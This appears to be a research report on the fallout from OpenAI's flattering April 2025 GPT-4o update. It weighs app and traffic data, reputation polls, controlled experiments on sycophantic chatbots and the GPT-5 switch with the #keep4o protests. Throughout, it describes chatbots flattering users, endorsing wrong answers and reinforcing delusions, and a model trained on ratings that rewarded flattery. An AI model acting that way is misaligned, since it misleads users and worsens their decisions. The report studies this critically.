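If OpenAI assigned people at random in its A/B test, it could use its records to check whether those who had HH and those who kept the older version were still using ChatGPT equally often six months later. Everyone eventually had the update for a few days, so this would compare longer exposure with shorter exposure, but it would be a fairer test than anything outsiders can do. OpenAI has published no such comparison.

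### Downloads, revenue and visits

Monthly estimates from outside firms fit the dates of the update more closely. The app-analytics firm Appfigures covered April in Ariel's *Downloads Dipped but AI is Still in the Lead!* (2025) and *ChatGPT Marks a Big Milestone! The Highest Earning Apps in April* (2025), and May in *Top App Downloads Recovered a Bit in May* (2025) and *The Highest-Earning Apps Saw Revenue Rise 17% in May* (2025). Website-visit figures come from the traffic-analytics firm Similarweb, via Voronoi's *ChatGPT vs X* (2025).

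| ChatGPT | April 2025 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App downloads | 52 million | 50 million | −4% |
| App revenue after store fees | $148 million | $180 million | +22% |
| Website visits | About 5.1 billion | 5.5 billion | +7% |

Only downloads fell. ChatGPT's average daily downloads were about 7% lower in May than in April, while the ten most downloaded apps together gained 4% over the month. ChatGPT was still the most downloaded app in the world, and April had been an unusually strong month for it. In late March OpenAI had released an image generator that could imitate the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, and the pictures spread widely. Axios' *OpenAI wins fresh funding — and momentum* (2025) reported Altman's claim that a million people had signed up in one hour. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT was the world's most downloaded app last month* attributed March's 46 million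 downloads to the craze.

Some decline was therefore likely as the novelty wore off. Downloads also did not keep falling. *Leading mobile apps worldwide in June 2025* (Okeyo, 2025) gives 50 million for June as well. Downloads count new arrivals, so they don't show how many users left. Someone who first installed ChatGPT in mid-May had never used the April update and could only have been put off by hearing about it.

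Revenue is better evidence about existing customers. A monthly subscriber who cancelled on 27 April would normally have had a payment due by late May, so the lost income should show up in May's total. But revenue grew by 22% that month, faster than the 17% for the ten highest-earning apps together. A mass cancellation is therefore very unlikely, though new subscribers could have offset a modest one. If customers worth 5% of April's revenue had left, growth would have been about 27% without their departure, which is just as plausible a figure. The estimates also leave out people who pay through OpenAI's website.

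Visits to the website rose too, but by an uncertain amount. In early May, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's user base expands while established web giants lose ground* (2025) gave Similarweb's total for April as 4.79 billion visits. Similarweb must have revised that upwards, because the growth rate it gave a month later implies about 5.14 billion. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), a World Bank study, used data from another firm, Semrush, to estimate 4.5 billion for April. The highest of these estimates is 14% above the lowest. Comparing figures from a single firm removes some of the error, but Liu and colleagues warn that Semrush also revises its past figures, and that website data miss much mobile app use.

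Similarweb's daily averages are more useful. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Gaining Market Share in AI Tools, With Google a Far Second* reports that visits to OpenAI's sites rose from around 150 million a day in late March to 190 million by 9 May, and were still climbing. If a tenth of that traffic had left after the update and not returned, the total should have dropped by nearly 20 million visits a day, which would be hard to miss.

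Growth in visits to AI sites slowed around the time of the update, so the two may be linked. Goodwin's *ChatGPT leads on generative AI traffic share, but Google is rising* lists Similarweb's figures for daily visits to all AI sites combined. These rose 15% in the four weeks to 25 April, the day OpenAI finished rolling out the update, but only 3% in the next four weeks. At the earlier pace, the sites would have had about 283 million daily visits on 23 May. They had 252 million, 11% fewer.

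The April update does not explain that whole gap. The earlier period began just as the image craze was taking off, so its growth rate was probably unsustainable. ChatGPT's share of the traffic also held steady at around 79%, so growth in visits to its rivals must have slowed too. If people had been leaving ChatGPT because of a fault in it, at least some of those rivals would have gained visits. Growth almost stopped between 23 May and 6 June, several weeks after the rollback. Many universities finish teaching at that time of year, and The Decoder infers from ChatGPT's weekday traffic that people use it mainly for work and study.

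The best evidence would be daily counts of uninstalls, app ratings and active users between about 20 April and 15 May 2025. None are known to be public, although analytics firms probably have them. Mockery of the update peaked on a Saturday and Sunday, when ChatGPT's traffic is normally about a third lower than on weekdays, so a drop that weekend would not by itself show that users had left. The previous weekend was Easter, so a sensible comparison would use several ordinary weekends from earlier in the spring.

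### Did rivals gain?

Visits to Google's chatbot Gemini rose by 28.9% in May 2025, to 528 million, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT continues to dominate the chatbot market with 5.49 billion visits*. Visits to Claude rose by 4.2%, while visits to DeepSeek and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, each fell by about 9%.

Gemini's growth does not appear to be a reaction to ChatGPT's flattery. Its share of AI traffic had already been rising for months, from 5.4% to 8.0% over the half-year Goodwin covers, and PYMNTS connects its April growth with the release of Gemini 2.5. In May, Gemini gained about 118 million monthly visits, while ChatGPT gained roughly 350 million. Claude was an obvious alternative for people who wanted less flattery, but it gained only about 4 million visits. Even if all of those came from people leaving ChatGPT, they would equal less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's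 traffic.

The Decoder also reports that Gemini overtook ChatGPT in app downloads in April and May, but Appfigures ranked ChatGPT as the world's most downloaded app in both months. The firms may count different things. Either way, many people install a second chatbot without giving up the first.

According to Similarweb's data for January to March 2025, most people who used ChatGPT used no other AI tool, whereas 86% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT. A typical ChatGPT user annoyed by the update would therefore have had to find an alternative and learn how it worked before switching.

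### The slowdown after April

The strongest sign of lasting damage could be data that the analytics firm Apptopia published in October 2025. Apptopia estimated that growth in new downloads of ChatGPT's app had slowed after April, according to the TechCrunch article *ChatGPT's mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use*. Monthly downloads were on course to fall by 8.1% in October. In the US, the average daily user was spending 22.5% less time in the app than in July and opening it 20.7% less often.

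Based on Appfigures estimates, downloads grew by about 13% in April, fell by 4% in May and were flat in June. The end of the image craze would have produced much the same slowdown even if OpenAI had never released the flattering update, because March and April had set such a high baseline.

The April update explains the drop in time spent even less well, because that drop was measured from July, more than two months after the rollback. The article lists several possible causes, including competition from Gemini, but Apptopia noted that both measures were already declining before Gemini's surge in September. Apptopia favored the explanation that people had finished experimenting with ChatGPT and now opened it when they needed it. The share of US users abandoning the app had fallen over the same period, whereas a loss of trust should have raised it.

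TechCrunch also suggested that OpenAI may have reduced engagement by making ChatGPT less sycophantic, first in April and then with GPT-5 in August. This idea can't be tested with Apptopia's data, which combine people who missed the old personality with people who had simply lost interest.

### What the opinion polls measured

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the companies that Americans mention most often. OpenAI first appeared in 2024, in 68th place with a score of 71.8, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia*. In 2026 it was 68th again and Anthropic was 15th, according to Axios' report on how Republicans and Democrats view AI companies.

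| Edition | When people rated the companies | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Start of 2024 | 71.8, 68th |
| 2025 | 6–22 March 2025 | No score or rank found |
| 2026 | 13 February – 3 March 2026 | 68th, no score found |

OpenAI's score in the 2025 edition, whatever it was, could not reflect the April update, because people rated the companies in March, before OpenAI released even the GG version of GPT-4o (Axios, 2025). The timing is easy to misread because Axios published the edition in late May, less than a month after the rollback, and asked some of its questions about brands and politics from 8 to 16 May. The score would be useful mainly as a baseline. A fall from 2024 would need its own explanation, because the average company lost 2.34 points that year, according to Axios' *Companies that kept DEI commitments saw higher reputation scores in 2025* (2025).

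OpenAI's unchanged rank suggests that its reputation did not collapse between 2024 and 2026, but a smaller decline could have gone unnoticed. A company's rank also depends on how the other 99 companies score, and the list changes from year to year. Only about 325 people rate each company. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, chance alone could move a company's score by about three points between editions. Harris also changed its formula in 2026, dropping attributes such as innovation and adding one for relevance, although Axios (2026) reports that this changed the average company's score by only 0.1 points.

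Too much happened between 2024 and 2026 to credit or blame one update. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users sued it, and its deal with the Pentagon became public during the last days of the 2026 survey. The clearest change in its ratings was a wider gap between the parties. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Flattery doesn't explain this well, because ChatGPT had flattered supporters of both parties. Axios instead points to Trump's embrace of AI and to worries about jobs, data centres and energy prices.

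The polling firm YouGov also tracks opinion of ChatGPT, but no scores from around April 2025 have been found. Its later results are mostly favorable. In an undated article published as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, YouGov gave ChatGPT 22.4 for general impression among Americans who knew of it, compared with 10.4 for the average AI brand and 15.2 for Claude. Any lingering distrust should lower the quality score, which YouGov describes as a measure of accuracy. ChatGPT scored 15.6 on quality, slightly behind Gemini at 17.6 but well ahead of Claude at 10.0. Claude led ChatGPT on customer satisfaction, however, by 62.5 to 55.0.

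In August 2026, YouGov reported that 33.7% of Americans who had recently used generative AI preferred ChatGPT to any other tool, with Gemini second at 18.2% (Agile Brand Guide, *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum*, 2026). ChatGPT was therefore still ahead of its competitors more than a year after the April update, but without earlier scores for comparison, these results cannot show whether it would have been more popular without the update.

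### A case where users did leave

The user revolt over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026 was visible in app data. US uninstalls jumped by 295% and one-star reviews by 775% on Saturday 28 February, and the reaction continued over the following days. Lee reports that average daily uninstalls from then until 3 March were 200% above the average for the previous 30 days, and that ChatGPT received over 5,000 one-star reviews on 2 March.

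Claude benefited immediately. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and that weekend it reached first place in Apple's US App Store, up from 124th a month earlier. On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time.

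Claude's rise in the App Store began before users boycotted ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, notes that Claude had climbed from 42nd place into the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's web traffic had also fallen by 5.6% in December 2025 while Gemini's rose by 28.4%, according to Fortune (2026), although ChatGPT recovered somewhat in January.

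The effect faded over the next two months but did not disappear. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April, according to The Verge (Bonifield, 2026). Some of that increase was due to growth in users. Monthly users rose by 78% in the year to April, so uninstalls per user rose by about 30%. In March, uninstalls per user were between two and three times the previous year's rate, depending on how many users ChatGPT had that month.

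The 30% rise in uninstalls in April 2026 is measured against April 2025, when ChatGPT was flattering users. If the flattery caused a burst of uninstalls, the 30% understates how unusual April 2026 was. Sensor Tower could easily check this, since it must have the April 2025 data to calculate the change.

ChatGPT's share of the US chatbot-app market fell from 45.3% in January 2026 to 38.1% in April, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), while Claude's grew from 1.5% to 13.1% and Gemini's stayed at roughly 25%. The Pentagon deal probably contributed to ChatGPT's decline, but Anthropic's advertising and any improvements to Claude may have contributed too. ChatGPT was still among the world's ten most downloaded apps in April, along with Claude and Gemini, according to Appfigures' *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April*.

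None of this appears in OpenAI's own user counts. The company announced more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers on 27 February, the day before the uninstalls surged, and gave the same two figures on 31 March. Both announcements would still have been true if weekly users had fallen from, say, 940 million to 905 million. A similar loss could have gone unnoticed in the weekly counts from 2025.

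### Why the Pentagon deal was different

People who objected to the Pentagon deal on moral grounds could protest by deleting the app. Users spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, and some accused OpenAI of opportunism because Altman had supported Anthropic's position shortly before signing. The April update amused or worried people, but few thought OpenAI was defending it, and Altman had called the personality annoying before most newspapers did.

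Users who wanted to leave ChatGPT also had an obvious alternative in Claude. Anthropic had turned down the terms that OpenAI's critics objected to, so switching expressed a preference between the companies as well as their products. Users posted instructions for transferring, and Claude had recently gained a feature for importing memories from other chatbots, which removed one of the main obstacles to leaving. In April 2025 no rival offered such a clear contrast with OpenAI, and if Shear was right, rival chatbots would soon flatter people too.

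OpenAI also reversed the April update within days, so users who disliked the flattery could wait for it to end. Altman defended the Pentagon deal and kept it, which gave people who objected to military work no reason to expect that waiting would help.

The quick rollback can explain why irritation with the April update did not lead to months of departures, but not why rivals gained so little at the time. In 2026 people began deleting ChatGPT within a day, before they could know whether OpenAI would back down. If flattery had provoked the same response, some users should have switched to Claude over the weekend of 26 April 2025, but Claude grew only 4% in May, so very few could have done so. The moral objection to the Pentagon deal and the availability of a rival that had not signed it therefore probably account for most of the difference in the first few days. Because both were present in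 2026, that episode cannot show how many people would have left if Anthropic had signed too.

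## Do people mark an assistant down for flattering them?

In most experiments, people rate a sycophantic chatbot higher than one that challenges them and about the same as an ordinary one. They sometimes trust it less, mainly when it both praises and agrees with them or when its constant agreement makes its answers useless. Experiments can test this more directly than the traffic and revenue figures from 2025, because researchers can randomly assign people to chatbots that differ mainly in how much they agree.

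### Sycophantic chatbots against critical ones

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments on personal conflicts, published in Science in 2026. In one, 804 people read about a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and imagined that they were the poster. Other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a randomly assigned AI reply that either defended the poster or said they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version of the model to treat the user's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified.

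In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher for quality, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale in the live chats. They also rated the sycophantic model 6–8% higher for capability and reliability, and 6–9% higher for moral qualities such as integrity. They rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. The same participants became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends, so the advice they rated higher may have been worse for them.

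These experiments compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that told people they had behaved badly, which ordinary chatbots seldom do. Cheng and colleagues checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. The experiments therefore show that people prefer something like the chatbots they already use to one that tells them they behaved badly, but not that they want a chatbot more flattering than usual, which is what OpenAI gave them in April 2025.

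The effect of sycophancy also varied with tone, though the evidence for this is fairly weak. When the written reply was impersonal, sycophancy raised people's stated likelihood of returning by about 0.8 points. When the reply sounded like a close friend, the results imply a gain of only about 0.3 points, and almost no gain in moral trust. Warmth and agreement together may therefore please people less than agreement alone.

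Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 500 American adults to describe a situation on which they wanted advice, then have three exchanges with each of three chatbots. One supported the user's views, one stayed impartial and one challenged the user. The chatbots appeared in random order, labelled A, B and C. Of the participants, 54.6% said they would most like to continue talking to the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order made a significant difference.

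People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice the most objective. So at least some participants recognised a trade-off between comfort and candour, and they chose differently. The 227 people who preferred one of the other two chatbots are a large minority, but they were only expressing a preference and might have put up with the sycophantic one.

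To test whether people tire of flattery over time, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to a group without one. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, many of them unwise, such as neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than in the group with the impartial chatbot. They also found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. About 16% of the people with a chatbot didn't finish all 12 sessions, but the share did not differ significantly between chatbots, so flattery doesn't seem to have driven people away. However, participants got a $10 bonus for finishing.

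People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those who used the impartial one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of seven), but few users would blame a chatbot for that.

Other evidence also suggests that sycophancy affects how a conversation feels more than what people conclude from it. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) recruited 616 people in the UK, most of whom spoke with GPT-4o about feminism for around ten minutes. Nearly all the conversations contained sycophancy. It was related to how users experienced the conversation, but not to whether they changed their minds. The researchers didn't assign sycophancy at random, so they can't be sure it caused the difference in experience.

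### Taking agreement away and adding more

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares sycophantic chatbots with an ordinary one, using four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions about its manner. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The mildly sycophantic version was told to affirm the user before gently raising any concerns, and the strongly sycophantic version was told never to say that users were wrong.

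Naveed and Fain randomly assigned each of 200 people to one version. Participants discussed three proposals with it: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated it on five-point scales. In a separate test without participants, the researchers repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions and recorded how many of its final answers were correct.

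| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Respect, compared with objective version | Satisfaction, compared with objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one for respect, satisfaction and trust, with trust averaging 3.73 against 4.26. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

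One likely reason is that the ordinary version was already very agreeable. In standard tests, it sided with the user's stated opinion 72–80% of the time, compared with about 50% for a model that ignored the user's opinion. Its average satisfaction rating was 4.41 out of five, which left little room for improvement. The study was also fairly small, with about 50 people per version. The differences in the table have margins of error of roughly a quarter of a point, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a small gain or loss from extra flattery.

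*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports a much larger experiment with a similar result. Its 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions, such as how to divide money between savings and shares or how much cash to give a stranger. Before most of the decisions, they discussed their first inclination with a chatbot for up to four minutes. Points in favour of that inclination made up 62% of those raised by an ordinary version of the chatbot and 77% of those raised by a more sycophantic version. Participants then rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one in a later conversation. They knew this choice would take effect for one participant in a hundred, which gave them some reason to answer honestly.

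Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this last result was only marginally significant. All three effects are tiny, but all count against extra flattery. The quality of the underlying model mattered more, as participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to choose a chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that current chatbots may already offer close to the amount of validation that users like best.

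Participants also had a practical reason to find the more sycophantic version slightly less useful. The ordinary chatbot, despite its bias, showed people things they hadn't considered. It made their answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution and generally moved them away from their first inclination. The more sycophantic version had almost no average effect on people's decisions.

In Naveed and Fain's second experiment, by contrast, users had little reason to prefer candour. The researchers had 198 people write two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and the other about noisy neighbours, and revise them with feedback from one of the four chatbots. People who used the objective chatbot added about 15 words on average, compared with about seven for those who used the mildly sycophantic one. But the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between any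 of the chatbots. The emails may have been too easy for better criticism to matter.

Judging by these experiments, the April update's extra flattery should have left users' ratings unchanged or slightly lower, since the March version was already flattering. Yet users preferred the update in OpenAI's own A/B test, perhaps because of its other changes. How the flattery was produced may also matter. The researchers instructed a model to agree, whereas OpenAI had trained its model partly on users' ratings, which would favour the kinds of flattery people liked.

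### What people say they want

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people describing what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. This seems to conflict with the low ratings for the objective chatbot and the majority who chose the sycophantic one.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the help people wanted from an AI and the help they felt a sycophantic one gave. They asked 228 people how important different kinds of support were when discussing a personal problem with either someone close to them or an AI. People turning to an AI cared much less about understanding and validation than those turning to a friend or relative, but just as much about practical advice. Another 391 people then discussed a problem with a chatbot, and felt that a sycophantic one gave considerably more understanding and validation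 than an impartial one, but no better practical advice. Even so, many people choose the sycophantic chatbot once they have tried it.

People who say they want honesty may mean it but still choose a sycophantic chatbot and rate it highly because they mistake it for an honest one. Cheng and colleagues found that participants used terms such as "objective" about as often for the sycophantic model as for the critical one. The surveys and experiments also involved different people, and a general question about AI may make respondents think of facts rather than a quarrel with a friend.

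In the coding experiment by Bo and colleagues, students rated the two chatbots they had used and gave opinions about chatbots in general. One said that agreement "makes me take things with a grain of salt" and would rather have a rude chatbot. Two others took an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning that an answer might be wrong. Yet as a group, the students enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot as much as the one that corrected them.

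### When sycophancy lowers trust

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) tested the effects of praise and agreement separately. In the study, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. Each chatbot was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and either adopted the user's opinion or consistently gave both sides. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed, using statements such as "The LLM agent's messages seemed insincere". These are the average scores out of seven, where higher means more authentic.

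| Tone | Gave both sides | Agreed with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |

In Sun and Wang's experiment, agreement made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic but made a complimentary one seem less authentic. They suggest that people take praise or agreement alone at face value, but suspect a motive when they get both. The April update combined the two, so this experiment best explains why it might have put people off. The results also suggest that a company could earn more trust by removing the compliments and keeping the agreement.

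But the effect was small. In Sun and Wang's analysis, this loss of authenticity lowered people's trust in the chatbot's competence and reliability by only about 0.16 points. Compliments also raised trust by about the same amount by making the chatbot feel more like a person. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The experiment therefore shows little about flattery as heavy as the April update's.

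*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) tested sycophancy that was hard to miss. Half of the 100 participants had standard ChatGPT to help them answer three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. The other half had a customised version built to agree with whatever answer they suggested. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

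That is by far the largest penalty for sycophancy in any of these experiments, but part of it was for uselessness, because a chatbot that approves every guess about Napoleon's death provides no information. Carro tried to separate people's dislike of agreement from their dislike of errors by showing half of each group the correct answers. Self-reported trust in the sycophantic version fell significantly only among people who saw the answers. But those who didn't see them were suspicious too. Of the 16 who used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, 15 said it was not reliable or accurate, and 12 blamed its habit of agreeing with them.

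These people noticed the sycophancy, distrusted the chatbot and carried on using it. A company that looked only at usage would have counted them as satisfied. Their trust may have been lower than measured, because anyone who consulted the agreeable chatbot and kept their original guess was counted as following its advice.

Carro's experiment has a serious weakness. She rejected 70 of the original 170 participants, some for failing to follow instructions and others because the customised chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. Only the sycophantic group could lose people to that malfunction, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Many participants also blamed the sycophancy on the customised version or the instructions they had been given, and 38% said they would keep using language models under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT. In April 2025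 the sycophantic version was standard ChatGPT, so users could not excuse it in the same way.

Sycophancy did much more harm to the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment, but most did not notice that it was the cause. They achieved 49% of the possible improvement in their faulty code with the chatbot that corrected them and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not statistically different from zero. They sensed that they had made less progress with the sycophantic chatbot and been offered fewer alternative ideas, but they rated the two about equally. Many who noticed a difference attributed it to their own questions. One thought they had done worse because their questions were irrelevant or uninformed.

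Carro's participants could see that the chatbot was repeating their guesses, whereas the students were struggling with a difficult subject and had no independent way to judge the advice. This may be why the more harmful chatbot got better ratings. If so, a company also risks less when its chatbot flatters users about a business plan or a relationship than when it agrees with a wrong date, because users can't look up the right answer about the plan or the relationship.

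Noshin and colleagues found that only about 1.29% of the Reddit discussions they collected reported that sycophancy had created a trust problem. The share among people who had noticed sycophancy must be higher, because the researchers' broad search terms also picked up posts from people who hadn't.

### How well the experiments match April 2025

None of these experiments used the April update, which OpenAI never made available to developers. Most of the researchers instructed a chatbot to be sycophantic, and how sycophantic it became varied between experiments. The more sycophantic chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* was only meant to help people feel confident in their inclination. Naveed and Fain's strongest version would abandon almost any fact under pressure, but their participants were discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree, not anything as absurd as a plan to sell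 excrement on a stick. Flattery is easier to recognise when the idea being praised is absurd, so more people probably noticed it in April than the experiments suggest.

The participants also had no history with the chatbots they were judging. ChatGPT's users saw a familiar assistant's behavior change overnight, which should have made the flattery more obvious. But regular users also had more to lose by leaving than someone rating an unfamiliar chatbot.

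Most of the experiments lasted a single session, but this matters less because the April update lasted only a few days. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, people's liking for the sycophantic chatbot did not wear off.

A larger concern is that the researchers paid nearly all of these people to hold a conversation and rate it, so participants had little reason to leave when the assistant annoyed them. They also seldom had to live with the results of its advice. A person deciding whether to leave a job may care more about good advice than someone with 20 minutes to fill in a survey. Cheng and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using real conflicts, but those conflicts were in the past and fairly minor.

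The most important thing missing from these experiments is public ridicule. Participants used the chatbot alone, and nobody showed them screenshots of it calling other people geniuses. Du and colleagues point out that a chatbot's flattery usually has no audience, but in April 2025 it had a very large one. Cheng and colleagues think preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, much as someone stops trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. The experiments therefore can't rule out a larger penalty among people who had seen the chatbot mocked. Researchers could test this by showing half of their participants a few of the April screenshots before they rate a sycophantic chatbot.

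Finally, people who say they would use a chatbot again may not do so. Cheng and colleagues found a 13% increase in average scores on a seven-point scale, which does not mean that 13% more people would have come back. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people which chatbot they wanted to continue with, but did not make them continue. When choices had some consequence, in Carro's optional questions and in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people leaned away from the more sycophantic chatbot. But both experiments compared it with an ordinary chatbot rather than an impartial or critical one, which may explain their different results better than the stakes do. Of all the evidence on how people respond to sycophancy, only OpenAI's A/B test tracked whether users returned to ChatGPT, and they returned more often to the version that flattered them.

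## What happened when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model?

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and so many users protested that it gave paying customers the old model back within days. GPT-5 flattered people much less, so the switch was nearly the opposite of the April update. The protest suggests that some users missed the flattery. But OpenAI changed much more than ChatGPT's manner that day, and some of the anger was unrelated to flattery.

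### How much less GPT-5 flattered people

In April OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on a signal that partly rewarded flattery. After the rollback, it only adjusted the model's system prompt. To reduce flattery in GPT-5, the company scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

OpenAI then tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on a fixed set of messages that might draw out flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. The company described this as a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI checked a random sample of answers to real users and found that GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying ones.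 These are relative falls, so if GPT-4o had flattered free users in one answer in ten, GPT-5 would have done so in about one in 32.

GPT-5 was compared with "the most recent GPT-4o model", which was probably the March version with its revised system prompt. If so, GPT-5 improved on the model that OpenAI had restored in April, and probably improved even more on the April update that OpenAI had withdrawn.

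OpenAI's figures have two weaknesses. The company trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score, so a test that used a similar score could overstate the improvement. It also didn't report whether people in the A/B tests rated GPT-5 higher than GPT-4o or came back more often, which would show directly whether users preferred less flattery.

An outside test supports the claim that GPT-5 was less sycophantic. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), research assistants held 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, pasting in messages that another AI had written while playing a troubled user. The 14 opening messages covered conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, and homemade science. Two research assistants graded every answer for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back. In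 the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5.

But GPT-5 was only slightly better on the helpful behaviours. Kirgis and colleagues say it was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The two graders agreed only moderately, and the same model could behave very differently when the team used it through the API. The results suggest that OpenAI moved people from a very agreeable assistant to a fairly agreeable one, so the protest was not a reaction to a harsh critic like those in some preference experiments.

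OpenAI also launched a choice of personalities with GPT-5, as it had promised in April. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) quotes the company saying that all of them "meet or exceed our bar" for reducing sycophancy. Users could change ChatGPT's tone but could not go back to GPT-4o.

### The #keep4o campaign

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, it gave most users no way to keep the old model. Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions and farewells, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

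Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts from X dated 6 to 14 August, the first nine days of the campaign. Two researchers read all the posts and sorted them by theme. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Most of the posts, 59%, fitted none of the ten categories.

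Some of these users had named their assistants, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another didn't care whether GPT-5 was more intelligent, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". A third had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice a huge blow.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people perform for an audience on X, as Lai acknowledges. The posts show what the campaigners wanted but not how many ChatGPT users agreed with them.

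The campaign continued after OpenAI restored GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gathered 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages, written between August 2025 and March 2026 by 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts each. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when the campaign began, so roughly one user in 110,000 posted under the hashtag. The posts had 58 million views, so many more people probably sympathised without posting, although one person can account for many views.

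OpenAI's conduct gave the campaigners more to resent. Wu notes that during the GPT-5 launch the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff, known online as Roon, called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and added, "I hope it dies soon." Roon later deleted the post. Some of these customers felt they were losing a friend, so a joke about retiring the model could hurt them.

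### How opinion changed on Reddit

A much larger study shows that hostility to OpenAI's models rose well beyond the #keep4o campaign. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to identify the AI models mentioned in each post and label the post positive, neutral or negative. Its labels matched the majority human label fairly well on a sample of 150 posts, scoring 0.82 out of 1. The researchers compared posts from equal periods before and after each major release.

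After GPT-5's release, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3. This was the worst shift for any OpenAI release in the study. Posts about OpenAI had been growing more negative for years, but at the average rate of 0.116 points a week, that increase would have taken about 89 weeks.

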